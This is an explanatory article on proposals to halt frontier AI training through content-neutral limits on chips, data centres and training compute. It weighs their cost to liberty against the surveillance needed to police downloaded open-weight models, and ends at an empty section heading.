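# A Hardwired Pause on Frontier AI Training: Content-Neutral Limits on Computing Power and Their Cost to Liberty

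## What a hardwired pause is and what content-neutral means

A hardwired pause is a halt to the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) through fixed numerical limits on physical inputs. The limits apply to AI chips, the factories that make them, the data centres that house them and the amount of computation that a single training run may use. In some versions, the chips themselves enforce the limits. The phrase describes a family of proposals and is not a legal term.

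Most of the proposals come from people who fear that AI systems far more capable than today's could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. Supporters say limits on hardware would also intrude on people less than the likely alternative, in which companies keep training stronger models, anyone can download some of them for free, and governments then try to police how people use them. Critics answer that society uses computing power for almost everything, so lasting state control over it would itself threaten freedom. To weigh these claims, a reader needs to know roughly how developers make AI models and where the hardware comes from.

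### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights. During training, a program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage takes less computing power but much more human labour.

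People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a figure the legal blog Inside Privacy took from the same assessment. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years for a run of that size. Thirty thousand H100s would need about 39 days at peak speed, but real clusters run well below that speed. The chips must also exchange results constantly as the weights change, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast links. This is why frontier training (training meant to produce models at or beyond the most capable that exist) takes place in large data centres.

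Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total adds up across hundreds of millions of users. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute per answer because they work through a problem in many intermediate steps. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a rule meant to stop training but allow inference needs a way to tell which one a data centre is doing.

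Once training ends, the model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Many companies keep the file to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others publish it, making the model open-weight. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the benefits to the public, who can run the model privately on their own machines, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently and depend less on a handful of suppliers. It also lists what the developer gives up. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a copy someone else has downloaded. The new holder can also strip out the safety mechanisms and pass the altered version on. No one can recall published weights, which is a large part of why supporters of a pause want to act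 before training starts.

### Where the compute comes from

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical ingredients of a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms because they are information, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count, test and keep from particular buyers. A cluster big enough for frontier training also draws a great deal of electricity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues concede that controlling compute has limits. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and some small specialised models may be dangerous too.

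A few companies dominate every step of the supply chain. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that produce it. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A handful of companies design the chips, and the research group Epoch AI tracks those from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, while the other giant cloud and internet companies rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Five companies that run data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned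 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest, mostly from these five companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A limit on data centres would therefore reach them through the companies they rent from.

Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. The unit is imperfect because a chip's usefulness depends on the task, but a numerical limit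 on hardware needs a unit of this kind.

### How a hardwired pause differs from its alternatives

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed draft treaty for a hardwired pause. The institute regards extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP and keep all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. It would also restrict some research into AI algorithms, because better algorithms could otherwise make AI more capable even under a fixed cap on computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal means for blocking training runs past a threshold.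 *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Senator Sanders's office, proposes a related measure. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States, but would not by itself limit training in existing ones.

A company can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it wanted time to improve the security around its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its makers intend. The company said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect the models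 already on sale and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length, set its own standard and can resume when it likes, and its competitors need not wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace and for legislation to secure it. Commenting on earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A hardwired pause is one drastic way to make pacing predictable and verifiable.

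Under licensing, an official decides on each developer or model separately. In one version sketched by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access. The United States has already made at least one such case-by-case decision. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then let the model return once the company had promised extra safeguards. An official with that power can approve a safe project, but can also favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. A fixed cap prevents such favours and punishments, but it also prevents anyone from approving a safe project that exceeds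 the cap, however good the developer's evidence.

Lastly, governments can make rules about what models may say or do. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei's earlier proposals for a deal between the United States and China included a ban on dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, and tests before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. To apply such rules, someone has to examine what a model produces or how people use it. The same package contained a speed limit on the use of AI to automate AI development and an option for the two countries to pause if the risks grew too high, so one plan can mix approaches.

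### Content-neutral in the ordinary sense

In the ordinary sense, a rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of what people say or compute, who they are, or what their purpose is. A cap on the size of training runs is content-neutral because an inspector can apply it by counting operations, without reading the model's output. A ban on models that give certain answers, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious, is not, because an inspector has to read the answers and decide which are banned. The term also has a technical meaning in American free-speech law, where courts review neutral rules less strictly, and a rule that is neutral in the ordinary sense might not count as neutral there.

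Neutrality is appealing because it gives officials less room to act against speech they dislike. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this worry about a bill on AI standards. It argued that even voluntary standards, combined with disclosure duties, compliance costs and aggressive auditing, could make developers narrow the range of lawful speech their models produce, and that one remedy would be to require the obligations to be content-neutral.

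A content-neutral limit can still be severe. A cap of zero would be content-neutral, but it would end all AI training. A less extreme cap would still stop a drug-discovery model as surely as a weapons-design model if both needed the same compute. Content neutrality is therefore relevant to the risk of censorship, but it is a poor measure of how much freedom a hardwired pause would take away.

### Two costs to liberty

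A rule can reduce people's freedom in two ways, which arguments about AI often conflate. The rule directly forbids certain things, and enforcing it gives the state power to see and do more. Alexander illustrates the difference with cocaine: the ban directly affects people who want the drug, while its enforcement brought unannounced police raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports, which also affect people who have never wanted any.

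Surveillance and restrictions on what people may do need not increase together. Bank monitoring doesn't prevent most customers from doing anything, but it records what they buy, down to a sandwich. Alexander discusses a plan with the opposite effect, which would bar companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. He considers this a real loss of freedom but says it involves no surveillance of the public, because the new models would never have been trained and no one would search home computers for old ones.

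A hardwired pause directly prevents developers from training larger models and deprives everyone else of whatever those models would have done for them. Scher and colleagues list this loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty. The harm from enforcement is harder to estimate. Under their plan, intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, partly by monitoring electricity use and encouraging whistleblowers, and inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They admit that this opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens more. Sastry and colleagues, who do not propose a pause, similarly warn that careless control of compute could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power in whoever runs the system.

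How intrusive a pause would be depends largely on where inspectors go. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regime that inspects only those companies might watch a small industry closely and leave nearly everyone else alone. If it had to follow chips into ordinary offices and homes, enforcement would be far more intrusive. Enforcing the alternative would also be intrusive, since policing models that people have already downloaded means looking for copies wherever they may be.

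People who weigh these costs differently hold three main positions. Scher and colleagues favour fixed limits that would stop frontier training until researchers know how to make it safe. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let training continue under government supervision, with registered chips, inspected data centres and public records of the size of training runs. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* summarises the plan as pausing software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, which is nearly the reverse of a cap on hardware. Opponents of strict compute limits think control on this scale is more dangerous than the risks it addresses, though some would keep export controls and identity checks on chip buyers.

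## Stopping frontier training by limiting chips, factories and data centres

The most detailed plan for a strict halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Unlike Plan A, it would stop frontier training instead of supervising it. It sets rules on who may make and buy AI chips, where owners may keep them and what anyone may train on them. It also deals with chips already sold and with research that could make the limits obsolete. Each rule covers a gap in the others. A cap on training is hard to enforce if officials don't know where the chips are, and a register of large clusters loses its value if better algorithms let small clusters do the same job.

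The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would hold a veto, and other countries would join over time. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the details up to date. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and no government has adopted the draft.

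### Making and buying chips

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would monitor production of the main processor and of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and then the testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

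Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because most AI chips come from one family of TSMC manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Some of the same processes also produce phone chips, but inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain complicates this picture.

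Companies in member countries could still buy AI chips, with a presumption of approval, but they would have to announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's consent. The rule for chip-making machines would be stricter, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can make chips for many. Selling such a machine, even to another member, would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

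### Housing chips, and how many one person may own

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power in one place would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. The same would apply to chips in different places if they worked together as one cluster or were connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit. So would seven of Google's TPUv7 chips, at 2.3 H100-equivalents each.

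Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is as long as inspectors could monitor it. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not regard this as a heavy burden, since cloud customers already use chips this way.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Reaching the limit would therefore take roughly 50 to 160 home computers, so it would affect almost no households, at least while chips and algorithms stay close to their 2025 level.

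Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a lower cap for individuals on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* proposes making it illegal for one person to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares take no pleasure in the rule and accept that something would be lost. They argue that a limit set too high would mean everyone dies, while one set too low would only hamper a few people with interesting projects and a lot of money, since nine H100s would cost at least $270,000.

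This reasoning has no natural stopping point. If any error on the high side is fatal, a limit of four chips or one is as justified as a limit of eight. In practice, the difficulty of enforcement determines how low the limit can go. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find, although they would let the technical body lower the figure to eight if necessary. According to a footnote in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from *If Anyone Builds It*, 16 is twice the book's "clearly-safe" limit but likely safe for some time.

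### What anyone may train

Under the draft agreement, developers could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without reporting them or seeking approval. They would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and obtain approval, and they could not carry out larger ones. Post-training would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which would also apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues accept that no one can stop people from running open-weight models already in circulation, but they think governments can still prevent large modifications to them.

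A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the agreement, companies could therefore keep offering their existing models, but they would have to train any new model with far less compute than the best existing ones used. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe all their numbers as best guesses.

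The prohibition above 10²⁴ FLOP is content-neutral in the ordinary sense, but the rules for the band below it are less so. A developer training a model in that band would submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its training data. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. Officials could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The earlier draft was less strict, since it treated a run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

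Officials could also make exceptions for activities they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions would reduce the burden of the halt. But they would also require officials to judge a project's purpose, which a purely numerical limit is supposed to avoid. The numbers are not completely fixed either, because the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would create a security risk.

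### How the two limits fit together

A short calculation shows why the draft needs a limit on clusters as well as a limit on training. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the chips do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which gives these times:

- 10²² FLOP ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

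Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheat. They suppose that the chips run at 50% of peak and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but roughly twice as fast. This gives 7.3 days and two years.

On either set of assumptions, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring would need years to complete a prohibited training run. The limit on cluster size is therefore the main means of enforcing the prohibition on small owners, and no inspector has to look at what they compute. It is much less effective at enforcing the other two thresholds. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks without reporting it, and the post-training ceiling in about six months.

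The draft requires continuous monitoring of large sites because even a daily inspection might miss a short training run. By the paper's figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

The remaining gap is that small clusters could cooperate. Ten groups of 16 chips could together complete a prohibited run in about six months if they could train efficiently over ordinary internet connections. The draft forbids pooling chips this way and bans research into training methods that would make it practical.

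### Checking how owners use the chips

Data centres could keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to tell inference from training. With the methods of 2025, training requires much more traffic between chips than inference does. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, so that they could run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

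The slow-cable method may not keep working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research that spread large-scale training across sites using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, with comparable results. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace on-site inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect that sufficiently secure ones would take two to five years to develop.

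A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the draft, both countries would also run independent checks with their own intelligence agencies, which partly makes up for this.

### Finding the chips already sold

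Owners would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into a registered facility. Governments could find those who do not come forward by searching the sales records of chip makers and server companies, interviewing technicians and posing as buyers on the black market. They could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them voluntarily. In the United States, the government could take chips under its power of eminent domain if it paid compensation.

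The difficulty of finding a cluster depends mostly on its size. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with 10,000 of them needs heavy electrical equipment that satellites can see. A few dozen chips leave far fewer traces. Under the paper's timetable, governments would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100. They would register the smallest clusters covered, those with 16 chips, only in the second year, well after the 120-day deadline.

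This delay matters because fairly small clusters can break the main prohibition. Under the paper's assumptions, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 117 days. The paper also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. To enforce the prohibition, a government would have to look beyond the well-known giant data centres and search for machines that fit in an ordinary server room, though not for single chips in people's homes.

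### The research ban

To protect the ceiling against algorithmic progress, the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned one. The ban would also cover funding, supervising, teaching and publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft allows approaches to AI outside machine learning to be added if they seem likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than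 people at all mental tasks.

An agency in each country would enforce the ban by staying in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalising violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees a year. The number of people supervised would depend on which of these groups a government chose to cover.

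The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend this ban as a necessity. It is also the least content-neutral part of the plan, because officials have to read and classify ideas, and it raises free-speech questions in the United States that a cap on hardware may not. Without the ban, the numerical limits would have to tighten every year to have the same effect.

### Countries that do not sign

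Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Exporting other advanced chips to these countries would need authorisation, and the draft defines advanced chips as 28-nanometre or finer. Their companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the proposal leaves open a ban on that too. Taiwan makes most of the chips but has an awkward diplomatic status, so the proposal suggests copying its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections through a separate agreement although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

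If a country or company still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could use the same measures against a member that cheats or a former member that starts again. A country that wants to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

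Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and that putting it in writing allows the agreement to restrict its use. One weakness of these restrictions is that a member may act on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent.

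### Ceilings built into the chips

Other proposals use fewer layers or set the limits elsewhere. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would move part of the enforcement into the hardware. In its most ambitious form, a tamper-proof case encloses each AI chip and a small supervising processor. The processor counts the chip's operations and attaches a digital receipt to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts gives the total compute behind a model, and the hardware stops the run before it passes the ceiling. No one could buy such hardware when the paper appeared in 2025, and the paper estimates it would take several years to develop.

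A simpler version could be ready within about a year. The chip's built-in software would allow a set number of operations, after which the chip would shut down or slow severely until its owner obtained a new licence. The licence could come on a physical device, so the scheme would work even for chips with no internet connection. But skilled attackers might forge licences or alter the software.

A budget for each chip also does not cap a training run by itself. At 40% of peak speed, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP would last one H100 about 29 days. A thousand chips with the same budget would have 10²⁴ FLOP in total, enough to reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft. The paper notes that developers could also split a large run into many smaller ones, so it combines the hardware controls with limits on cluster size, a global register of chips, and identity checks on people who rent large amounts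 of cloud compute.

Some of these tools do more than set a neutral limit on computing power. Cloud companies would ask large customers what they intend to do, and the licensing authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence because the chip is linked to a "disallowed actor". The paper also proposes hardware that encrypts a model's weights during training, so that a developer would need official permission to release them. Equipment that can enforce the same limit on everyone can also be used to single out one user, and only the licensing rules would prevent that.

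### A higher cap that also covers inference

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes much looser limits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. His cap on the total compute behind any model's output starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the draft agreement and more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also limit the speed at which models run to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which by his own rough conversion is about 100,000 H100s running a single AI system.

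The speed limit is there because an AI system that is not much smarter than a person could still become very powerful if it ran extremely fast or on a huge number of chips, which a cap on training would not prevent. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s). Aguirre does not expect the caps to be enough by themselves, so he would add strict legal liability and a licensing system for the riskiest models.

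He argues that the caps would be minimally intrusive. Checking compliance would mainly involve a handful of large companies, and the monitoring could record how much computing they do without revealing data or models. The claim is plausible at these levels, since no home or university computer comes near the caps. But he admits in a footnote that, within a country, his scheme resembles a nationalisation of computation because the government would have so much control over its use. He prefers that to governments merging with AI companies and controlling the most powerful software. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

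### Closing the chip supply chain

Some campaigners would rather have no advanced AI chips at all. Governments would close the plants that make them and buy back the chips in data centres, paying extra to owners who hand in unregistered ones. Nobody would then have to tell permitted from prohibited computing in thousands of machines. Anyone who cheated would also take much longer to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the supply chain disappeared, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others plenty of time to intervene.

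They considered this option and rejected it, because they think tracking can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Even after closures, officials would have to inspect the plants making phone and laptop chips to check that they made nothing else. They would also have to decide how many generations of chips to remove. Removing only the newest would leave many older ones that can still train models, while going further back would affect more products that have little to do with AI.

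### Moratoria on new data centres

A moratorium on new data centres is the only one of these ideas that has come close to becoming law in the United States, although most of its supporters are worried about things other than superintelligence. Critics of data centres complain about electricity bills, pollution and noise, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion to Senator Sanders's proposal in the House of Representatives, with several Democratic co-sponsors. In November 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also called for a moratorium and urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority.

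The proposal was still a bill in mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Congress has shown more interest in charging data centres for the power and grid improvements they need. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to open debate on a broad infrastructure bill that would do so, as Greenwood reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (2026). The bill would also speed up federal approvals for large energy projects.

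Maine came closest to a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have paused data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects on the grid and communities, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Both chambers passed it in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 12 November, two of its supporters, Nicole Grohoski and Sophie Warren, announced that they would bring a new plan for regulating data centres to the legislature that took office on 2 December (Butts, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, 2026). Several Maine towns, including Wells and Wiscasset, adopted their own restrictions in November. Moratoria have been proposed in at least twelve states, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an opinion piece that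 opposes them and argues that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that their supporters want to stop.

A moratorium is a weak way to stop frontier training because existing data centres stay open and companies can build elsewhere. Maine's threshold also has little to do with the amount of compute that worries Scher and colleagues. Counting only the chips' power draw, a site just under 20 megawatts could hold about 28,000 H100s. Half that number, running at 40% of peak speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. However, a national moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, and having fewer large sites would make a country easier to inspect if it later adopted a cap.

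### Who would lose what

Under most of the proposals, ordinary people would mainly lose the use of models that developers would otherwise have trained. Universities and cloud customers would also lose some control over the computing they already do.

| Proposal | An ordinary person | A university | A cloud customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Future models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from official exceptions. Existing AI services and home computers remain. | Unsupervised use of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and the freedom to do banned research. | Large training runs and some privacy, since inspectors check how data centres use their chips. |
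| Compute Pause Button | Future models above the ceiling. | Unconditional use of its own AI chips, which would need licences. | Anonymity when renting large amounts of compute. |
| Aguirre's caps | Future models above 10²⁷ FLOP and extremely fast AI systems. | Very little at first, unless it runs about 1,000 H100s or more. | Only projects on the scale of the largest AI companies. |
| Closing the supply chain | Most AI services, including existing ones that run on data-centre chips. | Its AI cluster, including any use for other sciences. | Rented AI chips. |
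| Data-centre moratorium | Possibly cheaper or faster AI services, if demand outgrows capacity. | New computing centres large enough to fall under the ban. | Extra capacity, and perhaps lower prices. |

The draft agreement would restrict universities more than one would expect from its hardware rules. A laboratory that had to move its chips to a monitored site could still use them remotely, but a computer scientist working on more efficient training methods might have to abandon the subject, even if the work could be done on paper or with a single chip.

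## The argument that a pause avoids surveillance of downloaded models

Some supporters of a hardwired pause accept these losses because they expect people to lose more freedom without one. If training continues, they reason, dangerous models will spread to computers everywhere, and governments will try to control what people do with those computers. The argument has four premises:

1. Open-weight models reach the abilities of the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, within months.
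2. No one can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards.
3. If such a model is dangerous, a government can limit the harm only by watching what people download and run. Otherwise it must accept the harm.
4. A limit on training acts on a few large firms, so a government can enforce it without watching anyone else.

If all four are true, a pause needs less surveillance than continued training does. Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) states the first two in full. He argues that even perfect safety work at the leading companies would gain between a few months and a couple of years, because an open-weight model would then have the same abilities without the protections. He proposes that we stop making and selling new AI chips for data centres. But he is concerned with catastrophe, not privacy, and he doesn't defend the claim that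 governments would have to watch users. The case for a pause as the freer option depends heavily on that claim.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

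Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI collects its estimates for general ability and for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks and simulated company networks to attack, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

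| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2025 or later | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
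| *How far behind are open models?* | 2025 or later | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well below the strongest closed American models. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

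The cybersecurity figures matter more for surveillance than the general ones, because hacking is the danger that has already led the American government to restrict a model. AISI found that the lag of open-weight models, which was between six and ten months during most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's figure for October is slightly longer, but it comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. On any of these measures, open-weight models catch up in less than a year.

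This could change if companies stopped giving their best models away. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and questions whether companies would still publish one that cost $10 billion. Moonshot has had a business reason to publish its models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own chips, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's hardware would allow. If such reasons weakened, companies could stop releasing new open-weight models even without a pause.

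### When such models fit on a home computer

People can't always run a downloadable model at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Running Ergo at a useful speed requires owning or renting a server.

Models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. That measurement is now more than a year old. More recently, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months.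 GLM-5.2 was itself four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, so by this forecast a home computer would trail that frontier by about two years.

This delay gives us less reason to expect searches of homes soon. For the first year or so after a powerful open-weight model appears, most of its users will run it on rented or company-owned chips. A government worried about misuse could start by monitoring cloud companies. That would still be surveillance, and a criminal group with its own servers could avoid it, but it would affect far fewer people than checks on personal computers.

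### What happens to safeguards after publication

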